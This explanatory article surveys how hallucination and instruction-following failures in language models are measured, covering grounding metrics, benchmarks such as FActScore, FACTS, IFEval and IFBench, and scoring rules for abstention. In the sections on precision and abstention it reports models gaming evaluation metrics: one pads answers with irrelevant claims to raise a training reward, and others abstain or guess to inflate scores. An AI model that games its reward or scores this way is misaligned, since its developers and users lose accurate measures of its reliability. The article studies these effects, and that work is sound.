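# Measuring hallucination separately from instruction-following failures in language model outputs

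## Inventing facts and ignoring instructions as two different failures

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Two kinds of error are common in its answers. A hallucination is a statement that is false or that is not supported by the evidence the model should have relied on. An instruction-following failure occurs when the model does not do something the user explicitly asked for. An answer can have either fault without the other, but evaluators often combine them in a single score and sometimes call them by the same name.

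In a shortened version of a test case from *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a man in Canada asks for two laptops, each costing 800 Canadian dollars or less, with a link to buy each one. Suppose a model with web search could return any of four answers, which differ only in what they report about one of the laptops. The first gives a price of 749 dollars, which matches the shop's linked page and is within budget. The second gives 699 dollars where the page lists 789, so the price is invented, but the laptop is within budget at either price. The third correctly gives 949 dollars, which is over budget. The fourth and worst gives 899 dollars for a laptop the shop sells for 1,049, so the price is wrong and both figures are over budget.

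| | Meets the request | Breaks the request |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded in the shop's page | Answer: 749 dollars. Page: 749 dollars. | Answer: 949 dollars. Page: 949 dollars. |
| Not grounded | Answer: 699 dollars. Page: 789 dollars. | Answer: 899 dollars. Page: 1,049 dollars. |

A claim is a single checkable statement extracted from an answer, such as "this laptop costs 699 dollars". The reference is whatever the evaluator checks claims against. Here it is the shops' pages, but in other cases it could be a supplied document, a product catalogue or the position on a game board. Grounding is the reference's support for an answer's claims. A constraint is one explicit requirement in the prompt, and the laptop request has three: the number of laptops, the price limit and the links. Constraint satisfaction can mean either the share of constraints an answer meets or a yes-or-no verdict on whether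 it meets them all. The answer with the 949-dollar laptop scores two out of three by the first measure and fails by the second.

Evaluators often write a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria for one prompt. Because reading thousands of answers is slow, they commonly have a second language model, the judge model, do the grading. The judge can count the laptops by reading the answer alone, but it has to open the shop's page to check their prices. If the answer had given a price of 699 dollars for a laptop that really sells for 1,049, only the stated price would have met the budget, and the answer's place in the table would depend on whether the evaluator uses the stated price or the listed one. Several other kinds of error are also hard to assign to one category, including what some researchers call intent hallucination, where the answer omits or misreads part of the request.

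Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the information is missing. A model that replies "I could not find two laptops at that price" makes no ungrounded claim about any product, but it also recommends nothing. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), counts a cautious answer as free of hallucination. That seems right for hallucination, but it doesn't show whether the user got what they asked for.

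### Grounding and truth

Whether a claim is grounded in the source is separate from whether it is true. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) describe a news article that mentions only a "Mr Juncker", whom the summarization model BART called "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name were correct, but neither appears in the article. The researchers labelled 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 BART summaries and found 441 that were correct but not inferable from the article, and 421 that were neither correct nor inferable. About half of the unsupported additions were true, and the real share may be higher, since the annotators marked an addition as non-factual whenever they could find nothing online to settle it.

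*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reported no consensus among researchers on whether a summary may contain correct information from outside its source. Cao and colleagues later argued that such background can help the reader. Whether an evaluator should object to it probably depends on how the summary will be used. Someone reading the news may welcome Juncker's title, while a lawyer who needs a summary of a witness statement wants only what the witness said.

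*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the reverse case, a claim that is grounded but false. A model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. This is wrong after the 2024 Paris Games, but it agrees with the model's training data, so the paper does not count it as a hallucination. In a contrasting example, a document places the 2024 Games on Mars. The user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris, which is true but counts as a hallucination under the paper's definition. When a shop's page shows last month's price and a model copies it accurately, the answer is grounded but false, like the Tokyo answer.

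Bang and colleagues therefore distinguish hallucination from factuality, meaning correctness about the world. Judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, which can be hard to find or itself in dispute, while judging hallucination, in their sense, requires only the material available to the model. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same distinction. The distinction is less clear in practice because few outsiders can inspect a commercial model's training data, and Bang and colleagues themselves use Wikipedia as a stand-in for it.

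Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, turn the choice of reference into a formal part of the definition. They begin with a reference world W, which fixes what counts as true for the task. A view function V picks out the part of W that the model can observe for a given input x, and a conflict policy P decides which source prevails when two disagree. Together W and P yield a truth function T, which assigns each claim c one of three values: true, false or unknown. If C(y) is the set of claims in an output y, then

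y hallucinates if and only if some claim c in C(y) has T(x, c) = false.

The opening example shows that whether a reply is a hallucination depends on W. A passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked for his address replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. The reply is a hallucination if W is the passage, which it contradicts, but correct if W is the real world.

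A claim with the value "unknown" does not make an output a hallucination under the formula. Suppose the shop's page shows no price and the answer gives 699 dollars. Nothing supports or contradicts the figure, so an evaluator who counts only contradictions will accept it, while one who requires support will count it as a hallucination. The stricter rule makes more sense for a shopper, because an invented price is useless even when nobody can refute it. The same model can therefore have different hallucination rates under the two rules.

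### Whether a broken instruction is a hallucination

All of these definitions deal with claims, but much of the literature uses "hallucination" more broadly. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2023) divides hallucination into two families. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's input or contradict themselves, and one of their subtypes is "instruction inconsistency". In the survey's example, the user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. Huang and colleagues argue that because developers train these models to follow users, consistency with the user's instructions is part of faithfulness. They count only unintended departures from non-malicious instructions,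 and exclude deliberate departures made for safety.

*HAD* (2025) distinguishes output that performs the wrong task from output that performs the right task but misses a requirement on format, length, subject or tone. It classifies both as faithfulness hallucination. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) instead makes "instruction hallucination" a separate category alongside factual and faithfulness hallucination. It covers output in the wrong format, ignored length limits, prohibited content and unanswered parts of a question. Cherif argues that these errors do more harm as structured applications depend more on output in an exact form. Yet HalluScan's composite score combines factual accuracy, coherence and the rate of fabrication, with no separate term for compliance with instructions.

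Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, define hallucination broadly enough to include failures to follow instructions. For any query q, they posit a set F(q) of acceptable responses and call every response outside it a hallucination. An acceptable response must follow the instructions in the query, I(q), so a response that fails to satisfy at least one of them is a faithfulness hallucination, even if every statement in it is true. In their example, a user asks when Joe Biden took office as president and whom he defeated. The response "Biden assumed the office of U.S. President on January 20, 2021" is correct but omits the opponent, so they classify it as a hallucination, though a milder one than a reply that addresses neither part of the question.

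This definition matches how users experience a failed answer, but it makes "hallucination" nearly a synonym for "unacceptable answer". Li and colleagues concede that their formula, read literally, counts even a correct response as a hallucination if its wording differs from that in F(q). I(q) also includes implicit instructions, which two evaluators may well infer differently.

The wide usage also has official support. In the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), NIST, the US standards agency, prefers the term "confabulation" for confidently presented falsehoods and extends it to outputs that diverge from the prompt or contradict earlier statements in the same context.

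Other researchers reserve the word "hallucination" for claims. In their unified definition, Liu and colleagues describe an agent (a model that acts on a computer) whose task is to click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The form has two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent announces that it will click "Submit", which is a hallucination because it asserts that a nonexistent button exists. An agent that reads the form correctly may still pick a bad action, which is a planning error, or disregard the goal, which is a failure to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues want the word to mark exactly the cases where the agent is wrong about what is on the page. HalluScore's annotators similarly label an unsupported real-world fact a hallucination and any other incorrect output an error. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, also distinguishes hallucination from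 failures to retrieve the right document and from faulty reasoning such as 1 + 1 = 3.

Bang and colleagues also object to Huang and colleagues' scheme, but their objection is that it mixes hallucination with factuality. Their own category of "intrinsic" hallucination covers text that contradicts the input query, so it could still include some instruction-following failures.

Much of the dispute depends on how to read the prompt. An older definition, from work on summarization and translation, calls text a hallucination if it is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. If the prompt counts as a source, ignoring an instruction is unfaithful to it, and the wide usage follows. But a prompt usually contains statements as well as instructions. An answer can contradict a statement such as "My brother lives in Halifax", but an instruction such as "Recommend two laptops" is neither true nor false,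 so a reply with only one laptop fails to follow it without contradicting anything. This favours the narrow usage, at least for measurement, because checking a claim starts from different material than checking an instruction. The exception is an answer that adds "both of these are within your budget" when they are not, since it makes a false claim about its own compliance.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the many overlapping schemes as a sign that the field is still settling its categories. Evaluators can proceed without a settled taxonomy, because counting error types separately matters more than whether they are all called hallucinations. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) include instruction violations among five types of hallucination, but test for each type with a separate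 yes-or-no question. They do so because one response can contain several types of error, and because different types must be checked against different evidence, which may be world knowledge, a source document, the prompt or the response itself.

### The cost of a merged rate

Some arithmetic shows what goes missing when the counts are merged. Let h be the share of answers with at least one hallucination, f the share that break at least one constraint, and b the share with both faults. An evaluator who reports the share of answers with any fault reports

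m = h + f − b.

Two hypothetical shopping assistants are each tested on 100 requests. The first invents details in 18 answers and breaks a constraint in 4, with 2 answers doing both. The second invents details in 3 and breaks a constraint in 18, with 1 doing both. The share of answers with at least one failure, m, is 20 per cent for each assistant, so the developers can't use m alone to decide what to fix. The first assistant's developer has to find out why its prices are wrong, while the second assistant's prices are mostly correct already and its developer needs it to respect the budget.

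Hallucination and instruction-following failures call for different repairs. In the unified definition of Liu and colleagues, better retrieval (fetching relevant documents before the model answers) changes what the model can see. Outside verifiers and training in abstention change how someone judges a claim's truth or how the model expresses it, and other training may improve the model's internal picture of the world. These methods all address hallucination, but none is aimed at a model that reads "949 dollars" correctly and recommends the laptop anyway. For that problem, Li and colleagues point to post-training, in which developers tune a model on examples of followed instructions and on human ratings of its answers. Even "hallucination" can be too coarse a label, since Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluWorld* that misreading a fact and misremembering an earlier decision call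 for different remedies.

A fix for one failure can also worsen the other. Li and colleagues warn that post-training meant to make answers follow instructions more closely often leaves a model overconfident, which may make factual hallucinations more likely. If a round of training removed ten broken constraints per hundred answers and added ten invented facts, with no change in the overlap, m would not change.

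Abstention is the plainest example. An assistant that declines every request never invents a price, so h is zero, and it never recommends a laptop, so f is 100 per cent. Liu and colleagues note that an agent unsure whether a Submit button exists can avoid a false claim by saying so, but the payment still does not go through. Bang and colleagues observe that abstention prevents hallucinated content without adding any knowledge. Rewarding a low h alone therefore rewards abstention to some degree.

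A hallucination score also does not detect broken constraints by itself. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, bases its hallucination score only on how faithfully models answer questions about a supplied text. Its developers also found summaries more than three times as long as the reference summary. Their existing metrics do not explicitly penalize this, so they plan to add a separate instruction-following metric.

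## How grounding is measured

Most automatic checks of grounding follow the same procedure. The evaluator splits an answer into claims, drops those that need no evidence, looks up the reference, labels each remaining claim, and combines the labels into a score. A judge model usually carries out most of these steps.

Suppose a shopping assistant writes: "The first laptop is a lovely machine. It costs 749 dollars, weighs 1.2 kilograms and has a two-year warranty." The first sentence is an opinion, so the evaluator drops it. The second contains three claims. The shop's page lists the same price but a weight of 1.6 kilograms, and does not mention a warranty, so the price is supported, the weight is contradicted and the warranty is unsupported. With one supported claim out of three, the answer scores 33 per cent.

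### Extracting and labelling claims

This approach dates from *FActScore* (2023), a measure first applied to biographies written by language models. Its unit is the atomic fact, a short statement that conveys one piece of information. A sentence can be partly right, and an evaluator who judges whole sentences has to decide how right is right enough. If A(y) is the list of atomic facts in an answer y, and C is the chosen knowledge source, then

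f(y) = (number of facts in A(y) that C supports) / (number of facts in A(y)).

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. The last two fit shopping poorly, since an invented warranty matters more to a buyer than an invented colour, and two shops may list different weights for the same laptop. Checking facts one at a time can also miss errors in how they are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that blends the lives of different people named Dick Hanley. Wikipedia supports every atomic fact in it, so the paragraph scores 100 per cent, although no such person exists.

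Later methods changed individual steps. SAFE (2024) checks claims against web search results. It also clarifies vague references, for example by changing "it weighs 1.2 kilograms" to "the laptop weighs 1.2 kilograms", and discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions, metaphors and hypothetical statements, for example (*Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, 2026). According to Amatya, Setty and colleagues in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), VeriScore's developers objected that SAFE's relevance step also discarded many verifiable claims.

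Keeping irrelevant claims also causes a problem, because well-supported statements that the user never asked for can raise an answer's grounding score. Amatya and colleagues retrained and compared five methods for making models more factual, using VeriScore for the long answers. When they filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced answers of substantial length.

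Evaluators also differ in their labels. VeriScore uses "supported", "inconclusive" and "contradictory", while SAFE uses "supported", "not supported" and "irrelevant". *DeepFact* (2026) merges "inconclusive" and "contradictory" into "unsupported" for its final scores. This merging amounts to the stricter of the two rules for unknown claims, because it treats inconclusive claims the same as contradicted ones. Under it, the laptop answer above has two errors.

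Searching the web for every claim is slow and expensive, so much recent work tries to make checking more efficient. FIRE (2025) searches repeatedly, stopping once it can decide a claim. VeriFastScore (2025) uses a single trained model to extract and check all the claims together. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact (2025) skips some searches when the evaluating model is confident, and consults longer passages than search-result snippets. The newest of these methods, *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), groups claims about the same person, thing or event. If the evaluating model is highly confident about a whole group, it labels the claims without searching. Otherwise it searches for evidence on the group, writes a short summary and reuses it for the related claims.

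Zheng and colleagues compared these evaluators on claims that humans had already labelled. The last column below gives the false support rate, which is the share of unsupported claims that an evaluator labels as supported.

| Evaluator | Web searches per answer | False support rate |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48.1% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% |
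| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 35.9% |

Even the best of these evaluators accepts more than a third of the unsupported claims. This inflates measured precision, although evaluators also reject some supported claims, which lowers it. Part of the problem is that language models tend to accept plausible text. Qwen3-8B, the small model underlying this version of EAVer, accepted about 90 per cent of unsupported claims without search or special training.

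### Claim-level and response-level scores

The evaluator can combine the claim labels in two main ways. Claim-level precision is P = S/T, where T is the number of checkable claims and S is the number of supported ones. In response-level scoring, the whole answer passes only if every checkable claim is supported.

The second rule is much harsher. If an answer contains ten claims and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is

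0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

If an answer passes only when every claim in it is supported, and errors are independent, a model with 95 per cent precision would pass on about 60 per cent of ten-claim answers and 36 per cent of twenty-claim answers. To pass on 95 per cent of ten-claim answers, it would need about 99.5 per cent precision.

Real errors often cluster, so independence is only a convenient assumption. A model that opens the wrong product page, for example, will get the price, weight and warranty wrong together. If 100 answers contain ten claims each and 50 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported, precision is 95 per cent. Half the answers pass if those 50 claims fall in 50 different answers, but 95 pass if they fill five answers. Calculating one score from the other therefore requires knowing how the errors are distributed across answers.

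Claim-level precision suits a reader who will check and correct a draft, since it indicates how much needs fixing. Response-level scoring is better for someone who will act on the answer as it stands. *DeepFact* uses an intermediate, sentence-level rule when it compares evaluators, so one contradicted claim makes its whole sentence contradictory but doesn't affect the labels of other sentences.

The Grounding test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scores each response as a whole. A model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only that document. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each decide whether the document supports every claim that needs grounding, and the test averages their scores. Grounded answers also fail if they do not address the request.

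Judging a whole answer correctly is hard. Cheng and colleagues tested the judges on 320 answers that people had already rated, about 79 per cent of them positively. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human ratings on 76 per cent of the answers and GPT-5 on 72 per cent. A judge that passed every answer would have agreed on 79 per cent but caught no ungrounded answers. Raw agreement is therefore a poor guide, so they chose their judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on grounded and ungrounded answers. The two judges scored about 65 out of 100 on macro-F1, compared with about 44 for a judge that passed every answer.

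### How the reference changes the result

The FACTS Leaderboard also shows how much a model's standing depends on what its answers are checked against. The Grounding test checks them against the supplied document. In the Parametric test, models answer short factual questions from memory, and the judge compares each reply with an answer human annotators confirmed in Wikipedia. The Search test also compares short replies with known answers, but its questions are harder to answer from memory and the model may search the web. A fourth test covers questions about images.

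| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 |

These percentages are from December 2025 and cover six of the fifteen models tested. OpenAI's o3 came fourth on Parametric and fourteenth on Grounding. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus came fifth on Grounding and tenth on Parametric. On Search the two models were less than two points apart. Someone who wanted a model to summarize contracts would choose differently between them than someone who wanted one to answer trivia questions, and a single "hallucination rate" would mislead at least one of these users.

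A score of 70 on one test does not mean the same as 70 on another, because the columns differ in more than their references. In Grounding, one bad claim fails a long answer, while the other two tests grade a single short fact. Cheng and colleagues also made the Parametric questions hard by keeping only those that five open-weight models all got wrong. Comparing rankings is safer, because every model was given the same questions within a column. Abstention also explains some low Parametric scores. GPT-5 mini, which scored 16.0, declined to answer 68 per cent of the questions. Abstention explains little of Claude 4.5 Opus's score, since the model declined only 14 per cent and was right on 35.5 per cent of those it attempted.

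The choice of reference can change a grounding score even when the answers stay the same. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) cites an earlier study, UFO, which found that verdicts depend on which source of facts the evaluator receives. Amatya and colleagues likewise found that changing the evidence source moved their results more than any of the five training methods did. Grounding scores are therefore hard to interpret without a named reference and hard to compare when their references differ.

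### Why precision rewards saying little

A biography that consists of one supported claim has a precision of 100 per cent. The FActScore paper acknowledges that a model may score higher if it abstains often or writes fewer facts, even though users want neither.

The usual remedy is to add a measure of recall, meaning how much of the desired information an answer contains. For an open question nobody can list all of that information, so Wei and colleagues, who created SAFE and the LongFact set of long-answer questions in 2024, used a target number of supported claims, K. As *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) explains, their measure, F1@K, addresses the trade-off between the quantity and the quality of information. With S supported claims out of T,

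P = S/T,

R = min(1, S/K),

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R).

Recall rises with each supported claim until the answer has K of them, and further claims add nothing. The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either of them is low. Three invented answers show the effect:

| Supported claims / all claims | Precision | F1@20 | F1@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 2 | 100% | 0.18 | 0.04 |
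| 20 / 25 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| 30 / 60 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.38 |

The two-claim answer has the highest precision but by far the lowest F1@K at both values of K. Which of the other two ranks first depends on K. With K at 20, the second answer has enough supported claims for full recall, so its higher precision puts it first. With K at 100, the third answer ranks first because it has ten more supported claims, even though half of its claims are unsupported. Amatya and colleagues set K at 19 and 20 for their two sets of long-answer tasks, based on the median claim counts in an earlier pool of answers, while one of the methods they reproduced uses 100. In their experiments, too, changing K affected the scores more than any training method did.

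*Only Say What You Know* (2026) calls the recall term "helpfulness", but this term counts supported claims whether or not they help answer the question. If a user asks for a laptop's price, an answer that omits the price but gives twenty accurate facts about the manufacturer gets a perfect F1@20. Some evaluators avoid this by deciding in advance which facts an answer should contain. *CitizenQuery* checks answers to questions about public services against a set list of facts, and VeriFact, another recent method, builds reference lists of facts for long answers. This takes more work for each question, but recall then measures whether the answer contains the right information.

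The same problem arises when developers use such a score to train a model. FactGRPO, another of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, includes the term S/(1 + T) in its training reward. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 1/2, while one with nine claims, all supported, scores 9/10, so padding raises the reward even at perfect precision. The model that Amatya and colleagues trained this way included irrelevant claims in 36 per cent of its biographies.

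### Abstention and the incentive to guess

A grounding metric needs a rule for scoring abstentions. FActScore leaves them out of its average. Excluding them can inflate a model's score, as Amatya and colleagues saw with KnowRL, a method that gives partial reward for declining to answer. In their reproduction, the KnowRL model's score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 2.00 to 5.71, largely because the model abstained on most of the questions and the metric excludes refusals.

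Counting abstentions as wrong creates the opposite incentive, which is to guess. In the Parametric test, o3 answered 57.0 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7 per cent correctly. But o3 declined only 1.9 per cent of the questions and GPT-5 declined 13.3 per cent, so o3 gave wrong answers to about 41 per cent and GPT-5 to about 31 per cent. On the questions they attempted, GPT-5 was correct 64.3 per cent of the time and o3 58.2 per cent.

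In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination persists partly because benchmarks reward guessing. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers choose and tune their models by such scores, so they favour models that guess when unsure. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They doubt that extra hallucination tests will help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

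Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the prompt and to penalize errors accordingly. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle case, which is a slip.) A threshold of zero restores ordinary grading. OpenAI, where several of the researchers worked, drew a broader conclusion in its summary of the paper: hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

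Penalising errors can reverse a ranking. In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. Without a stated scoring rule, o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but with a penalty of one point per error it would score −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

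They also tested a simple safeguard on four frontier models. The model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models' scores also rose.

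Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely name a confidence threshold, and that grading every reply as right, wrong or abstaining leaves no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess". In their 2025 paper, they again score at the response level, counting any response with at least one falsehood as an error, but they suggest that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for long answers.

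### Replies to the proposal

A penalty for guessing should help when a model is unsure and guesses anyway, but some errors seem to have another cause. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. In one example, the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the physicist who did not formulate special relativity. A model may still pick Einstein because his name is so strongly associated with relativity. Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent across eight model configurations, and many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model often has the knowledge but fails to apply it. If it is also confident in the wrong answer, which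 they did not measure, a stated confidence threshold would not lead it to abstain.

A second reply is that models may not obey the threshold. "Answer only if you are more than 75 per cent confident" is an explicit constraint, so a poor score under Kalai and colleagues' scheme may come from missing knowledge, bad estimates of confidence or a failure to follow the instruction. Their results do not establish which. All four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, which suggests some compliance, but at penalties of 3 and 9 each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

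Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether abstention depends on the stated confidence threshold or on the prompt's wording, using twelve versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on 20 per cent of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91 per cent. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it reduced it by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it. The models were responding to the wording and largely ignoring the threshold, so the rise to 91 per cent does not show that they had become properly cautious.

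Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so they did not have to estimate it. Their choices still barely depended on the threshold. This suggests that they failed to apply the rule, though Moon notes that some models still weighed their own confidence alongside the stated figure.

These results may not carry over to the largest models, and earlier tests had mixed results, according to Moon's summary. In one, frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would maximize their score. In another, GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of questions when the threshold was only 10 per cent, which was far more cautious than the instruction called for. In a third, abstention barely changed with the penalty.

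One way around the problem is to take the decision whether to answer away from the model. Moon had each model answer every question and judge whether its answer was correct, used labelled questions to convert that judgement into a probability, and kept only the answers above a threshold. As the threshold rose, the share of questions answered fell as it should, from 46 per cent at 0.5 to 17 per cent at 0.75 and 4 per cent at 0.9. But the method needs suitable labelled data. When the labelled questions came from one trivia set and the test questions from another, the result at 0.75 was worse than abstaining on every question.

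Models can also be trained to follow stated confidence targets. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt did not produce distinct behaviour for different targets, and proposes a new method for teaching a model to adjust its decisions directly. Moon's own attempt had partial success. A model trained on two thresholds answered 17 per cent of questions at an unfamiliar threshold of 0.3 and 31 per cent at 0.5, though it should have answered fewer at the stricter threshold. Training on four thresholds fixed the order. But in both versions, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt at a threshold of 0.75 made the model answer about 93 per cent of the questions, when it had previously abstained on nearly all of them.

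Moon recommends that when evaluators state a scoring rule, they report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

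## How constraint satisfaction is measured

Evaluators can check most constraints with code or a judge model. For example, a few lines of code can check whether an answer has fewer than 100 words, and a judge model can assess whether it suits a ten-year-old reader. The two methods differ in what they can cover and how reliable they are. A confidence threshold is harder to check because an evaluator cannot see how confident a model is.

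### Constraints that a program can check

The best-known program-checked test is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They listed 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as staying under a word limit, including certain keywords, using no commas or writing in all capitals. They attached one to three of these to a basic task such as writing an essay. They then used a language model to help remove prompts with conflicting instructions (five paragraphs in under 20 words, for example) and rephrase the rest, and edited the results by hand. The final set has 541 prompts.

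Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions that a model follows. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it follows every instruction. Zhou and colleagues compute both under a strict and a loose rule. Under the strict rule, the program checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it, which can fail an acceptable reply. For example, if an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the asterisks used for bold prevent an exact match. Under the loose rule, the program also checks versions of the reply with bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed, and the reply passes if any version does. Removing the first line gets rid of openings such as "Sure, here it is:", but it can also bring an overlong answer under its word limit, so the loose rule passes some replies that should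 fail.

| Model | Prompt-level, strict | Instruction-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89% | 83.57% | 79.30% | 85.37% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 43.07% | 55.76% | 46.95% | 59.11% |

In these 2023 results, the lowest and highest scores differ by more than 8 points for GPT-4 and by 16 points for PaLM 2 Small, so an "IFEval score" is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which of the four it is.

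Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, noted that models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80 per cent on IFEval, and argued that most models had overfitted to its 25 instruction types. To test this they built IFBench, which has 58 new constraints and 300 prompts. The underlying requests come from real chatbot conversations withheld from public release. Some constraints are natural, such as a range for the word count, and others are contrived, such as writing every Nth word in French or using two statements for every question. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both much larger, scored below 50 on IFBench.

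Scores have risen considerably since then. In Artificial Analysis's *IFBench Benchmark*, a ranking by an independent testing company, Grok 4.3 leads with 83.3 per cent, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9. Models of similar general ability can score very differently. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, listed GPT-5.5 at 75.9 per cent and three Claude models between 54.3 and 58.6. One of these, Claude Opus 4.7, was only three points behind GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's general index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggested that developers train heavily for coding and tool use, and that those gains rarely carry over to precise instruction following.

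Small differences between published IFBench scores may come from how each evaluator ran the test. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model that runs on personal devices, averages four runs over 294 tasks. *DIAL* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust how closely a model follows an instruction, keeps only 219 of the 300 prompts.

### Requirements that need a judge

No short program can decide whether a letter is polite or whether a summary captures the main points of ten reviews. For such requests, *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses yes-or-no questions that experts wrote for each prompt. One prompt asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, each beginning with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. Its eight questions include whether there are exactly ten reviews, whether each is one sentence long and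 whether the summary captures the overall sentiment. No question gets partial credit, so if one review runs to two sentences, the answer to the length question is "no".

InFoBench has 500 prompts and 2,250 questions. If prompt i has m(i) requirements, and r(i, j) is 1 when the answer meets requirement j and 0 when it does not, the score is

DRFR = (sum of all r(i, j)) / (sum of all m(i)).

DRFR stands for Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio. An answer that meets six of the eight hotel requirements adds six to the numerator and eight to the denominator.

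Splitting the request into questions makes human graders more consistent. Three experts graded five models' answers to 50 prompts, once with an overall mark from 1 to 5 and once with the questions. Qin and colleagues then measured how far the experts agreed on which of two models had done better, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.28 with overall marks and 0.53 with the questions, a clear improvement but still only moderate agreement. Some of the questions concern matters of taste, such as whether a title is appealing.

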